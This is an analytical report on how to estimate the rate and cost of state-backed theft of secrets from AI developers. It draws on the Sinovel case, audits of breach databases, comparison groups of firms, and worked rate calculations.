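American Superconductor (now AMSC) supplied wind-turbine components to its main customer, the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel. On 7 March 2011 an insider downloaded AMSC's source code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. A jury later convicted Sinovel of stealing AMSC's trade secrets.

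AMSC's components used encryption, and the company doubted that anyone at Sinovel could have broken it. According to WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018), AMSC therefore looked for an employee with the access, motive and ability to leak the code, and checked who had travelled to China. The search led to an engineer at its Austrian subsidiary. A 2013 indictment alleged that Sinovel had given him a contract worth $1.7 million.

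This was theft by an insider, so it doesn't belong in a count of network intrusions. But the court case produced several figures for the damage, which is rare for stolen source code.

| Measure | Amount | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| People's records exposed | None reported | Harm to customers or staff |
| Fine on Sinovel | $1.5 million | The legal maximum |
| Engineer's alleged contract | $1.7 million | The price of his help |
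| Restitution | $57.5 million | The compensation the companies agreed on |
| AMSC's losses, as found by the court | More than $550 million | Harm from the theft |
| Loss alleged in the indictment | More than $800 million | Harm according to prosecutors |
| Fall in shareholder equity | More than $1 billion | Investors' lower valuation of the company |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* gives the court's figure and the restitution terms, under which Sinovel had already paid $32.5 million and owed another $25 million within a year.

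If Advisen recorded the court's figure, the theft would be among the largest 1.4% of losses in its data, at about 5,000 times the median. If it recorded only the fine, the theft would be among the 85% of events with losses below $2 million. IBM's survey would probably exclude the case because it involved too few records, although the survey's category for lost business could in principle include the loss of AMSC's main customer.

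It is also hard to say how much of the damage came from the theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million and had agreed to buy over $700 million more in products and services, which together make up the $800 million that prosecutors alleged. With the source code, Sinovel had less need to buy from AMSC. But it might have bought less or paid late even without the theft, in which case AMSC would still have suffered part of the same loss.

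Because the thief was a customer with written contracts, prosecutors could calculate the lost sales. If an intelligence service had copied the code and passed it to several manufacturers that had never dealt with AMSC, prosecutors would have had no cancelled orders to add up. AMSC might have noticed only that it was winning fewer new customers.

### Other ways to value a stolen secret

Companies know what they spent on research, so development cost is the easiest alternative to calculate. But it measures what the owner spent, and the owner still has the research. Suppose a developer spent $300 million on a model that a rival could now match for $100 million, because chips and training methods have improved. Stealing the weights saves the rival at most $100 million, plus the time it would have needed. Development cost can also be hard to assign to research secrets. A short memo that cost almost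 nothing to write could explain which of 200 experiments worked and save a rival from repeating most of the others.

Lead time lost measures how much sooner a rival catches up because of the theft. Suppose a rival would have taken 12 months to match an AI developer's model on its own, but does so in four with stolen research. The developer has lost eight months of its lead, and if being ahead earns it an extra $20 million a month, the loss is $160 million. Lead time lost is closer to the harm that an AI developer worries about than any count of records, but nobody can observe how long the rival would have taken without the theft. If published papers and newly hired engineers would have let the rival catch up in six months anyway, the loss is two months, or $40 million.

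An analyst can estimate what a theft cost a listed company by comparing the change in its share price with the rest of the market, but investors react to several things at once. In an insider-trading complaint, the SEC recounts that AMSC warned of poor results on 5 April 2011 because of its deteriorating relationship with Sinovel. Some of the billion-dollar fall in value could therefore reflect the loss of a customer rather than of the code, and the two are difficult to separate. A privately held developer has no share price. At a company worth $2 trillion, a loss of $500 million would be 0.025% of its market value, far too little to detect among ordinary daily movements.

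The damage also depends on whether the thief can use what it took. Johansmeyer distinguishes between "competent" thieves, who can put stolen intellectual property to use, and "incompetent" ones, who can't. Even an incompetent thief leaves the victim with costs, because the company has to work out what is missing, how somebody might use it and whether to change its commercial plans. A simple estimate would separate these costs from the harm that requires a competent thief:

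**expected damage = response costs + P(thief can use the secret) × loss if it does**

With response costs of $2 million and a possible loss of $500 million, the expected damage is $52 million if the thief has a 10% chance of using the secret and $402 million if the chance is 80%. For stolen model weights, that chance depends partly on whether the thief has enough computer chips to run the model, which the victim may not know. Sinovel made the kind of turbines the AMSC code was written for, so it could use the code more easily than a thief from another industry. The estimate also leaves out harm to anyone other than the victim. For example, a state could use stolen weights for intelligence work without taking customers from the developer.

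National estimates of intellectual-property theft try to include all victims, but they can't show how many thefts occurred. Johansmeyer calls economic cyber espionage a $9 trillion risk to companies, which appears to describe what they could lose rather than what thieves have taken. An estimate of actual losses might assume that theft costs some percentage of national output. In a $30 trillion economy, 1% would be $300 billion a year and 3% would be $900 billion, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed percentage. Even a correct total of $300 billion could represent about 545 thefts as costly as the court found the theft from AMSC to be, or 30,000 thefts that cost $10 million each.

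## How many known state intrusions at technology companies can be found in these sources?

Analysts can test how complete a database is by checking it against a separate list of events that belong in it. If an analyst had a list of 50 known state intrusions at technology companies and found 10 of them in the VCDB, the database would cover 20% of that list.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of the VCDB or the DBIR. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn review 13 related datasets in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* and describe what each is for, but they don't measure how many events the datasets share. In the small audit of ten intrusions below, at least five appear in a securities filing and at least one led to a personal-data notice. Most of the other possible records have not been checked, so the true numbers could be higher.

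### How to run the audit

Counting state intrusions requires a rule for which ones qualify. One possible rule is to count only cases in which a state-backed group entered a technology company's own systems to obtain secrets. This excludes failed attempts and the 2023 theft from OpenAI's forum, because OpenAI believed that hacker had no ties to a government. It also excludes attacks on a company's customers. In *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting*, Hajizada and Moore similarly exclude news stories about Apple users who fall for phishing.

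The list of known intrusions must come from a source other than the one being tested. If an analyst collected cases from securities filings, every case would have a filing, so the list couldn't show how many intrusions the filings miss.

The analyst also needs rules for deciding when two records describe the same intrusion. To remove duplicates from their merged data, Guo and colleagues assumed that an organisation doesn't suffer two incidents of the same type on the same day. But espionage cases rarely have one clear date. A database could date the theft of HPE's emails to the day it began, or to the day the company learned of it, told investors or wrote to affected people. If four databases each used a different date, matching by day would count one intrusion as four. It is safer to compare the attacker, systems and period described in each record.

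Company names can mislead as well. HPE's services business became part of a new company, DXC Technology, in 2017, so a database could list an earlier intrusion there under either name. HPE has also suffered more than one state intrusion, so an entry under its name could refer to a different intrusion from the one being looked up.

A source can include an intrusion without identifying it as espionage, as HPE's letters did. The analyst should count these cases separately.

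An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a record is missing. About 4% of the VCDB records that Aziz and colleagues examined had no victim identifier, and a search by name would miss all of those. The VCDB is an open file, so an analyst could read every record with a state-affiliated or unknown actor from the relevant years before concluding that a case isn't there. Any case without such a search is "not checked", which gives a range:

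**lowest possible coverage = found ÷ all cases**

**highest possible coverage = (found + not checked) ÷ all cases**

Suppose the analyst finds 10 of the 50 intrusions in the sources, confirms that 25 are missing and can't check the other 15. Coverage is then between 20% and 50%. Dividing the 10 by the 35 resolved cases gives 29%, but that assumes the sources cover the unchecked cases at the same rate.

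### Lists that could serve as the benchmark

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, has catalogued state operations since 2005 in its *Cyber Operations Tracker*. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project, publishes the *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*. Scholars of international security compile the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID) and describe its second version in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*.

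| List | What it includes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CFR tracker | Publicly known operations by actors with suspected ties to a state | Nearly 200 at launch; 76 operations in 2019 alone |
| EuRepoC | Publicly reported incidents with a political dimension; since February 2023, also any incident at critical infrastructure | 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024 |
| DCID 2.0 | Operations between rival states | 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020 |

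CFR's entries are hard to compare with breach records because the entries don't all describe the same kind of thing. According to Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022*, the entries for that year include the targeting of journalists at one company, News Corp, several broad campaigns against Ukraine, and an entry that is just the name of a hacking group, Earth Lusca. CFR also tags victims by country and by broad categories such as "government" or "civil society". An analyst would have to read the entries to find the technology companies, and many entries won't name any.

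CFR acknowledges that its tracker over-represents countries where English is widely spoken. Harry and colleagues found evidence of the same bias in their own database. When they added a news-monitoring service that covers more than 65 languages, the American share of recorded events fell from 48.8% to 36.9%. They think the fall reflects better coverage abroad, not a change in attacks. A benchmark drawn mainly from English-language news would make an American breach database look more complete than it is.

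Under EuRepoC's *Methodology*, an incident has a political dimension if it affects political or state institutions, has links to a state or a political motive, or becomes a public political issue. This definition is broad enough to include state theft from a software company. The codebook, EuRepoC (2023), includes foiled operations only if the intruder got into the network at some point. The analyst would still have to filter out the criminal attacks on critical infrastructure that EuRepoC began adding in 2023, because they would otherwise look like a jump in state activity.

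DCID is narrower because it only includes incidents between rival states. It would omit a Chinese theft from a Dutch chipmaker unless its compilers count China and the Netherlands as rivals. Espionage makes up 61% of its 433 incidents, or roughly 264. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023), the dataset's journal article, gives a total of 429 instead.

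Two other American lists are easier to read. *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concentrates on state actions, espionage and attacks that cost more than $1 million. But CFR used this timeline as a source, so a case in both lists doesn't have two independent confirmations. *Cybersecurity*, from the Congressional Research Service, lists 44 campaigns between 2012 and 2024 that the American government has attributed to states. An official attribution is stronger evidence of a state's involvement than a suspicion in the press, but this list is much shorter.

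The Maryland database of Harry and colleagues would be the easiest to match by company, because each of its 16,382 events has an identifiable victim. Its coders record industrial espionage as a motive and intellectual property as a type of stolen data. Criminals account for 74.5% of the events, so an analyst would first have to select the state cases. The database would exclude most of the BRICKSTORM intrusions because it requires an identifiable victim.

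### The nearest published comparisons

Hajizada and Moore compared news reports of attacks with companies' annual reports to the SEC. Their news source was Hackmageddon, a volunteer project that recorded an average of 1,783 attacks a year from 2017 to 2022. After they removed attacks on unlisted companies and attacks on customers, 110 remained. The victims mentioned only 46 of the 110 (42%) in their annual reports.

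Hajizada and Moore also read a random sample of annual reports, from 1,300 of the 7,809 companies that had used the word "cyber". They found 20 attacks, of which five were also in Hackmageddon. Hackmageddon listed six other attacks on the sampled companies that were missing from the annual reports. Neither source was close to complete. The annual reports included five of Hackmageddon's 11 attacks (45%), and Hackmageddon included five of the annual reports' 20 (25%).

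Quiet intrusions seem less likely than ransomware to appear in both sources. About 59% of ransomware attacks did, compared with two of the 13 attacks that were neither ransomware nor data breaches. Espionage without a confirmed theft would probably be among those 13, but the study doesn't identify state attacks, and 13 cases are too few for a reliable percentage. The study also covers years before Item 1.05 required companies to file promptly about material incidents.

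For *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) sent freedom-of-information requests to the British regulators that receive reports of serious disruption to essential services. They found 30 reports of cybersecurity incidents for 2024. Over a slightly different 12 months, the National Cyber Security Centre handled 89 incidents that it classed as significant or highly significant. Ali and Hicks suggest that the reporting rules may miss around two-thirds of such incidents.

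This compares totals, not individual cases. If all 30 reports concerned incidents among the 89, coverage would be 34%, but if only ten did, it would be 11%. The Centre also helps organisations that the rules don't cover. Still, the details regulators released fit the idea that rules about disruption miss espionage. In England's health sector, all five cyber incidents that met the reporting threshold were ransomware, but five of the 14 advisories about real attacks that CISA and allied agencies published in 2024 concerned espionage. The agencies choose which attacks to publicise, so this share isn't an estimate of how common espionage is.

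Researchers can match many records of breaches that involve personal data. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) pairs 803 incidents in state filings with the same incidents in the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse archive. It uses the pairs to estimate how many people a breach affected nationally from the number affected in one state. Espionage cases seldom appear in either source.

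### Operation Aurora

On 12 January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, later known as Operation Aurora, ran from mid-2009 until that December. At some companies, the hackers targeted the systems that store source code, according to *Operation Aurora*, a page from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a software industry group. AI developers keep their training code in similar systems.

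According to Exabeam's *Operation Aurora*, Google said the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other companies. CNCF puts the total at more than 34 organisations and names eight: Google, Adobe, Yahoo, Symantec, Rackspace, Northrop Grumman, Morgan Stanley and Dow Chemical. Wikipedia's *Operation Aurora* lists four companies besides Google that publicly confirmed the attackers had targeted them: Adobe, Akamai, Juniper and Rackspace.

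Together these accounts name ten organisations, fewer than 30% of CNCF's total. Some of the ten may have been targeted without losing data. An analyst can search a database for the ten but not for the two dozen or more that were never publicly named.

### Cloud Hopper

Cloud Hopper was a campaign against managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for other businesses. Once inside a provider, the intruders could use its connections to reach its clients. PwC and BAE Systems described the campaign publicly in April 2017. In December 2018 the American government charged two Chinese men over it and alleged they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security.

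The indictment refers to clients in at least 12 countries but doesn't name the companies. Reuters later identified eight providers, including HPE, IBM, Fujitsu and Tata Consultancy Services, and a few of their clients, such as the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson. It also reported that some providers had withheld information from clients whose systems the hackers had entered. A client that never learned of the intrusion couldn't have reported it to a regulator or insurer.

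### Chimera and NXP

The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that a group called Chimera, which researchers link to China, had been inside the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP from late 2017 to early 2020. The intruders took chip designs. NXP confirmed the theft but said it hadn't caused material damage.

More than three years before the newspaper story, NXP mentioned in a securities filing, its annual report for 2019, that it had learned in January 2020 of a compromise of some of its systems. But a coder who read only that filing couldn't have recorded a theft of designs or a state actor.

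NRC also connected the group to a break-in at the Dutch airline Transavia. Transavia announced the breach in early 2020, after finding that the intruders had obtained passengers' data. The theft of NXP's designs reached the news almost four years later.

Chimera also carried out the 2018–19 campaign against chip companies in Taiwan. Johansmeyer reports that the victims included TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, and that the campaign put more than 30,000 of the companies' computers at risk. He found no estimate of the financial loss.

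### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code programming tool to attack about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The group succeeded in only a small number of cases.

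Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. It closed the group's accounts and notified affected organisations, but didn't name the organisations publicly. Most known intrusions are discovered on the victim's side, so outsiders seldom learn how many other companies the attackers failed to enter. Anthropic could see many of the failed attempts because it could see the attackers' activity. Under EuRepoC's rules, a target would count only if the group had got into its network, which would leave a few victims instead of thirty.

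TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* says the 2026 report covers the first period in which researchers documented a state-sponsored attack executed by AI. The article doesn't name the attack, and even if it is this one, Verizon's breach data may not include the victims.

### Ten intrusions and the records they left

The audit combines these cases with five others. "Not checked" means the audit includes no adequate search, so it is not evidence that no record exists. The audit does not include a search of individual VCDB records.

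| Intrusion | Personal-data notice | Securities filing | VCDB record | Other public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2009–10 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Google's announcement; ten organisations named |
| Cloud Hopper, made public in 2017 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Indictment and news; eight providers named |
| NXP, 2017–20 | Not checked | Yes, a brief mention | Not checked | Newspaper report in 2023 |
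| Taiwanese chip companies, 2018–19 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Security firm's report |
| SolarWinds campaign, 2020 | Not checked | Yes, from FireEye | Not checked | News and government statements |
| HPE, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Not checked | News |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Not checked | Yes | Not checked | News |
| BRICKSTORM, 2025 | Victims unnamed | Victims unnamed | Not checked | Google's report |
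| F5, 2025 | Not checked | Yes | Not checked | News |
| Campaign disclosed by Anthropic, 2025 | Victims unnamed | Victims unnamed | Not checked | Anthropic's report |

Five of the ten cases left a securities filing and the other five are unresolved, so the share that left one is between 50% and 100%. The range for personal-data notices is 10% to 100%. For the VCDB it is 0% to 100%, so the share is entirely unknown. Someone with the file could fill in much of the VCDB column in a day or two.

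Even the lower limit of 50% for securities filings is too high an estimate for other intrusions. The Microsoft, HPE and F5 cases are well known largely because the companies filed, so they aren't a fair test of whether filings capture state intrusions. Without those three, two of the remaining seven cases (29%) appear in filings, and the other five are unresolved.

If one filing is enough for a "yes", a campaign can also count as covered when most of its victims filed nothing. This was true of the SolarWinds campaign in December 2020. The security firm FireEye filed a Form 8-K that month, but according to Intelligize's *Huge Hack Highlights Disclosure Dilemma*, many other companies, including Microsoft, knew at about that time that the hack had affected them and had not filed one.

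Another way to look for espionage is to read every filing for a given year. In *The SEC's 8-K cybersecurity incident disclosures for 2024*, a review by the security company ReversingLabs, only the incidents at Microsoft and HPE could be labelled espionage. Other filings may also involve espionage, because a company can describe an intruder simply as "unauthorised".

### One campaign or thirty victims?

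An audit's result depends heavily on whether the analyst counts campaigns or companies. If a database had records for Google and Adobe but for none of Aurora's other victims, it would cover the one campaign but only two of the ten named organisations (20%), and under 6% of the more than 34 that CNCF counts. An AI developer needs the count of companies, because a rate per firm-year has firms in its denominator.

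Cloud Hopper could count as one intrusion, as eight if each provider is counted, or as many more if each client is. SolarWinds could count as roughly 18,000, the number of customers who installed the infected update, or as about 100, the number of companies that the White House said the intruders had gone on to exploit. A count of thefts of secrets should use the smaller number at most, since some of those companies may have lost nothing important.

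EuRepoC offers its data in several forms. The main file has one row per incident, while the file on victims can have many. In the file on pairs of countries, an intrusion that affected companies in three countries can appear three times. DCID, by contrast, may combine many separate attacks into one operation. Dividing the number of matches in one of these files by the number of incidents in another would give a meaningless percentage.

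The ten rows in the audit aren't independent either. Chimera accounts for two of them, and American officials attribute the SolarWinds, Microsoft and HPE intrusions to the same Russian service. Press reports have linked the F5 intrusion to BRICKSTORM. The ten rows represent only about six attackers, so one group's habits, or one government's decision to publicise that group's work, could change the result a good deal.

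### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can't run this audit on the DBIR because its cases are anonymous. F5 appears in the report's summary of the year's news, but that doesn't show whether the F5 theft is among the 22,625 breaches. Even Verizon might not be able to tell. The contributors would have to search their own files for the companies on the list and send Verizon only the number they found.

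Pooled insurance claims have the same problem, although each insurer knows its own policyholders. An insurer could check which companies on the list had bought a policy and how many of those had filed a claim for the intrusion. If 20 had policies and two filed claims, the claims would include 10% of the intrusions at insured companies. Without the number of policies, a missing claim could simply mean that the company had no insurance.

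Even a complete audit would overstate how much of all state spying a database contains, because every list consists of intrusions that became public. For the VCDB, which accepts only public events:

**coverage of all state intrusions = coverage of public ones × share that become public**

If the VCDB contained 40% of the public cases and one state intrusion in ten became public, it would contain 4% of all state intrusions. The share that becomes public could be even smaller. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents of all kinds are publicly reported. At that rate, the VCDB would contain 1.2% of state intrusions. There is no comparable estimate for espionage alone.

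The coverage found in an audit is therefore an upper limit for the VCDB. It is a less certain limit for the DBIR and for insurance claims, which can include intrusions that never became public. For example, a forensic firm might have reported a dozen state thefts to Verizon that are on none of the lists. But no audit of this kind can count intrusions that no victim has discovered, because they are missing from both the contributors' files and the lists.

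## Which firms should an AI developer be compared with?

To turn a list of known intrusions into a rate, an analyst has to decide which companies could have been on it. An AI developer is a software company, a research laboratory and a business of a certain size, and each description puts it in a group with a different history of theft. The probability we give an event can change with the group we place it in, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that this problem affects other theories of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency, including some that treat it as a degree of belief. A security chief who relies on judgement instead of counting still has to decide which past cases are relevant.

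A narrow comparison group resembles the developer more closely but contains fewer incidents. Perhaps three companies train advanced models, have more than 1,000 employees and keep their weights in rented data centres. An analyst could learn little from one theft among them, or from none. A group of several thousand large companies contains many incidents, but most of those companies have nothing like model weights to steal.

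*By what metric do you judge a reference class?*, a forum post on forecasting, points out that people can almost always pick a reference class that gives the result they want. At an AI company, a security team that wants a bigger budget could choose chip makers that spies have stolen from, and a finance team could choose all companies with similar revenue.

### Two industry labels for one company

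Verizon usually sorts victims by the first two digits of their code in the North American Industry Classification System. A coder could classify an AI developer as a software publisher, which would put it in Information with telecoms companies, broadcasters and film studios, or as a research laboratory, which would put it in Professional services with law firms and accountants.

| DBIR, 2026 edition | Information | Professional services |
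|---|---|---|
| Confirmed breaches | 1,099 | 2,558 |
| Espionage motive | 16% | 5% |
| Espionage breaches, if Verizon knew every motive | about 180 | about 130 |
| Internal actor | 11% | 3% |

The espionage share is three times as high under the first label, although the developer's risk is the same under both. The estimated numbers of espionage breaches are much closer, because Professional services had more than twice as many breaches in total. Pooling the two industries would give about 8%. None of these figures is a rate. Verizon also warns that industries can look different because of their reporting rules, the outside scrutiny they receive or the number of cases in the sample.

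One study can rank the same industries in different orders. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) estimates how likely a company is to have at least one security incident in a year. It draws heavily on Advisen's collection of public incidents, which has more than 150,000 entries and now belongs to Zywave. The latest yearly estimates are 11.2% for manufacturers and 8.4% for Information companies. But an appendix puts Information companies at 1.55 times the median industry and manufacturers at only 1.03 times, perhaps because the appendix covers a longer period.

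For incidents in general, choosing the right industry label may matter less than it seems. An earlier edition, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022), found that incident rates vary much more among companies within an industry than between industry averages. Guo and colleagues similarly criticise insurers for often setting prices from revenue, industry and expert judgement. When they added more than 500 other facts about each company, such as its customer reviews, they could better predict which types of incident it would have. Predicting the number of incidents remained difficult even with thousands to learn from, and there are far fewer known cases of espionage.

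### Companies with similar revenue

Revenue is an easy basis for comparison because listed companies publish it and there are many companies of each size. Cyentia's latest estimate is that a typical organisation's chance of at least one incident in a year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. The chance is 1.2 times the median for all organisations at companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, about 2.5 times the median from $10 billion to $100 billion, and about 3.5 times above that. If a developer's revenue grew from $5 billion to $50 billion, its estimated risk would therefore roughly double.

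These estimates cover every kind of incident, including ransomware, fraud and accidental leaks. Cyentia notes that the public filings in its data seldom identify the attacker, so nobody can calculate the espionage share of those incidents directly. Multiplying the 9.3% by Verizon's worldwide espionage share of 13% gives about 1.2%, but Verizon's share comes from a different set of cases, many of which never became public.

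The 9.3% is also probably too high for a typical company, because Cyentia has no reliable count of all the companies in the world and so divides by those that already have an incident in its database. It argues that companies prone to future incidents have probably had one before. In 2022 it also published estimates that divided by all registered American companies instead.

| Annual revenue | Chance of an incident, counting only companies in the database | Chance, counting all registered US companies |
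|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | 11.53% | 0.46% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 12.95% | 2.18% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 17.04% | 6.56% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 21.93% | 14.20% |
| More than $100 billion | 29.33% | 29.30% |

The largest companies are about 2.5 times as likely to have an incident as those in the smallest group if you count only companies in the database, and about 64 times as likely if you count all registered companies. The two methods give similar figures for the largest companies, presumably because nearly all of them are already in the database. Counting all registered companies gives too low a figure if many of them hardly use computers or don't have to disclose incidents. Cyentia said in 2022 that counting only companies in the database probably overestimates the risk, but the 2025 edition uses only that method because it is the more cautious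 choice for risk managers.

An analyst can avoid this difficulty by starting from a list that doesn't depend on incidents, such as the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue. According to Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20* (2020), about one in four of them suffers a loss event each year, and more than 60% had at least one incident over ten years. If every company had faced the same independent 25% chance each year, about 94% would have had an incident in that time. Incidents probably cluster at certain companies, so the average can be a poor estimate for a single company. The average also depends on how many companies the list includes. Claims Journal (2020) reported from the same analysis that the chance was about one in two for the top 250.

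The rate also falls if the analyst counts only serious leaks of personal data. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) examines 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024 that each affected at least 10,000 people. If all of them happened at firms in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies, the rate was about 2% per firm-year. A theft of model weights alone would not meet the 10,000-person threshold.

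States were responsible for some of the most expensive incidents at companies of all kinds. The extreme-loss edition of Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) found that state-affiliated actors were behind about one in five of the 103 largest loss events from 2015 to 2019. But those 20 or so events aren't a count of espionage, because they include NotPetya, which destroyed data, stole no designs, and accounted for nearly a fifth of the money lost.

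### Narrower groups

The other candidate classes contain companies whose secrets a state is more likely to want. This table gives examples of intrusions, not a full count.

| Class | Case for it | Number of firms | Some known state intrusions | Chief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar revenue | Many companies and incidents | 1,000 in the Fortune 1000 | Seldom identified in filings | Most members hold little that a spy would want |
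| Large software and cloud companies | Similar code stores and cloud systems | Depends on the minimum size | Google, Microsoft, HPE | Huge networks, with many ways in |
| Chip makers | Valuable designs that a rival can copy | Depends on whether designers and suppliers count | NXP, several Taiwanese companies | The known cases come largely from one group |
| Security and identity vendors | Strong defences, and secrets useful to spies | Depends on which products count | FireEye, Mimecast, perhaps F5 | Spies often want a way into their customers |
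| AI developers | The same assets | Perhaps 5 to 15 leading ones | No reliable count | Very few firm-years |

Large software and cloud companies keep source code much as an AI developer does, and some also train advanced models. But a company with 200,000 employees and dozens of products gives an intruder many more ways in than a developer with 3,000 employees. An intrusion into the larger company's legal department email also counts as much as one into its research servers.

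Chip makers may be a better match for the value of the stolen files. A rival can use a copied chip design without repeating the research behind it, though it still needs a factory, much as a thief with stolen weights needs computing power. However, a single group, Chimera, carried out the intrusions at NXP and at the Taiwanese companies. If it had chosen another industry, the rate for chip makers would look much lower. The number of firms also depends on whether the class includes companies that only design chips, or companies that make machines for chip factories.

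Security vendors protect other companies' systems, and identity vendors manage their logins. Both expect skilled intruders to target them, and a leading AI developer should expect the same. These vendors may seem to be spied on more often than other companies partly because they are better at detecting spies and because their customers need to know when a product is unsafe. Analysts may also disagree about which companies belong in this group. For example, some might include F5, which sells network equipment, because some of its products control logins.

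An analyst can't place some victims in any of these classes. For example, the unnamed technology companies in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed could be cloud providers, chip makers or neither.

Other AI developers seem the closest match, but their history is too short to give a precise rate. Suppose there are ten of them, with an average age of five years, and no state is known to have stolen weights from any of them. The observed rate over those 50 firm-years is zero, but a true rate of 6% a year would still produce no thefts about 5% of the time. The data would therefore be compatible with any rate from zero to about 6% a year, even if every theft had been detected.

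Analysts also have to decide what counts as an AI developer. Google develops advanced models, but hackers stole its intellectual property in Operation Aurora long before today's models existed. If the developer is Google's AI laboratory rather than the whole company, a theft from its advertising business shouldn't count. Public data may not separate the two. Cyentia suspects that holding companies have such a high incident rate partly because its data list subsidiaries' incidents under the parent.

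### Six intrusions and two rates

The choice of comparison group can change the rate even if everybody agrees on which intrusions happened. As a made-up example, suppose an analyst knows of six state intrusions among 20 technology companies over 15 years.

**rate = intrusions ÷ (firms × years) = 6 ÷ (20 × 15) = 2% per firm-year**

All six were at the eight companies that most resemble the developer. For those eight alone:

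**rate = 6 ÷ (8 × 15) = 5% per firm-year**

Over ten years, an annual rate of 2% means an 18% chance of at least one intrusion, while 5% means a 39% chance. With only six events, chance alone makes both rates very uncertain. If intrusions are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.7% to 4.4% for the 20 companies and 1.8% to 10.9% for the eight.

The calculation also assumes that every company existed for all 15 years. If five of the 20 were founded ten years into the period, they contribute 25 firm-years instead of 75, and the rate rises from 2% to 2.4%. Companies that closed or merged should count only for the years they operated.

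Whether 5% is a better estimate than 2% depends on how the analyst chose the eight companies. If they were the ones that spent the most on research at the start of the period, the rate may be higher because spies are more interested in such companies. But choosing them after reading about the intrusions would have inflated the rate.

### Choosing companies because spies got in

Statisticians call this error selecting on the outcome. In its extreme form, the analyst includes only companies that have had an intrusion. Suppose 100 companies all face the same true rate λ of 2% per year for T = 15 years. About 30 intrusions occur, and they hit about 26 of the companies, because some have more than one. Dividing the 30 intrusions by the firm-years of those 26 companies gives about 7.7%, nearly four times the true rate. In general:

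**apparent rate = λ ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))**

The apparent rate can't fall below one intrusion per company in 15 years, or 6.7% a year, however low the true rate is. Cyentia's method has a related problem, because it divides by the number of companies with an incident anywhere in its database, whether or not the incident happened in the year being measured.

An analyst can make the same mistake without noticing. When choosing companies similar to an AI developer, the analyst may think of Microsoft, F5 and NXP because their intrusions were in the news, and forget similar companies with no known intrusion. The analyst can avoid this by setting the selection rule before looking at any incidents. For example, the rule could include every listed software company with more than $1 billion in revenue on 1 January 2011, and keep all of them in the count whatever happened later.

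### What the intruders reached

An intruder at a comparable company doesn't always steal its most valuable asset. The hacker who breached OpenAI obtained details of its AI technology from a forum, but ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that no training data, algorithms or results are believed to have been exposed. If a state had been responsible, the case would count as a theft of research secrets but not of weights.

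**rate of asset theft = rate of intrusion × P(intruder takes the asset | intrusion)**

If two of the six invented intrusions reached the victim's most valuable files, the rates fall from 2% to 0.7% for the 20 companies and from 5% to 1.7% for the eight. That share is hard to estimate, partly because missing logs can hide a theft. Intruders may also use what they take first to get further in, as those who broke into Microsoft did with the emails they copied, so an analyst who judged intrusions too early would count some thefts as harmless.

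The asset to count also differs between classes of firm. It might be a design at a chip maker, or the keys to customers' accounts at an identity vendor. An AI developer's model weights may be easier to protect than either if few employees need to copy them, but its research secrets are spread across messages, documents and people's memories. The developer therefore needs separate rates for its weights and its research.

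### When the target becomes more valuable

A developer's own past can also be misleading. Suppose it published most of its research for its first six years, then trained a model that several governments wanted. Six years without a known theft would be a poor guide to its current risk, because a spy could have learned much of the same research by reading its papers. States choose their targets, so a more valuable asset can attract more attempts and more skilled attackers. But the developer may also have improved its defences, so the rate of successful theft won't necessarily rise in proportion to the asset's value.

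An average over many years hides this kind of change. In the invented example of 20 companies, if one of the six intrusions came in the first ten years and the other five came in the last five, the rate was 0.5% a year in the earlier period and 5% in the later one, but the 15-year average is 2%. Using only recent years would help if the companies had recently become more attractive to spies, but it leaves fewer firm-years, and victims have had less time to find the latest intrusions.

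Cyentia found that the yearly chance of an incident more than doubled for smaller companies after 2008 but fell for those with revenue above $100 billion. Cyentia's 2025 report gives that fall as 50% in one place and a third in another. AI developers that grow into this top group might benefit from whatever caused the decline, perhaps bigger security budgets. But Cyentia only speculates about the cause, and defences that stop criminals may not stop a state.

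### One rate or a range?

No class of companies is clearly the right comparison, so an analyst can calculate rates for several and report them all. Readers can then see how much the answer depends on the choice, and a security team can't present only the rate that suits it. If very different classes have similar rates, the choice matters less.

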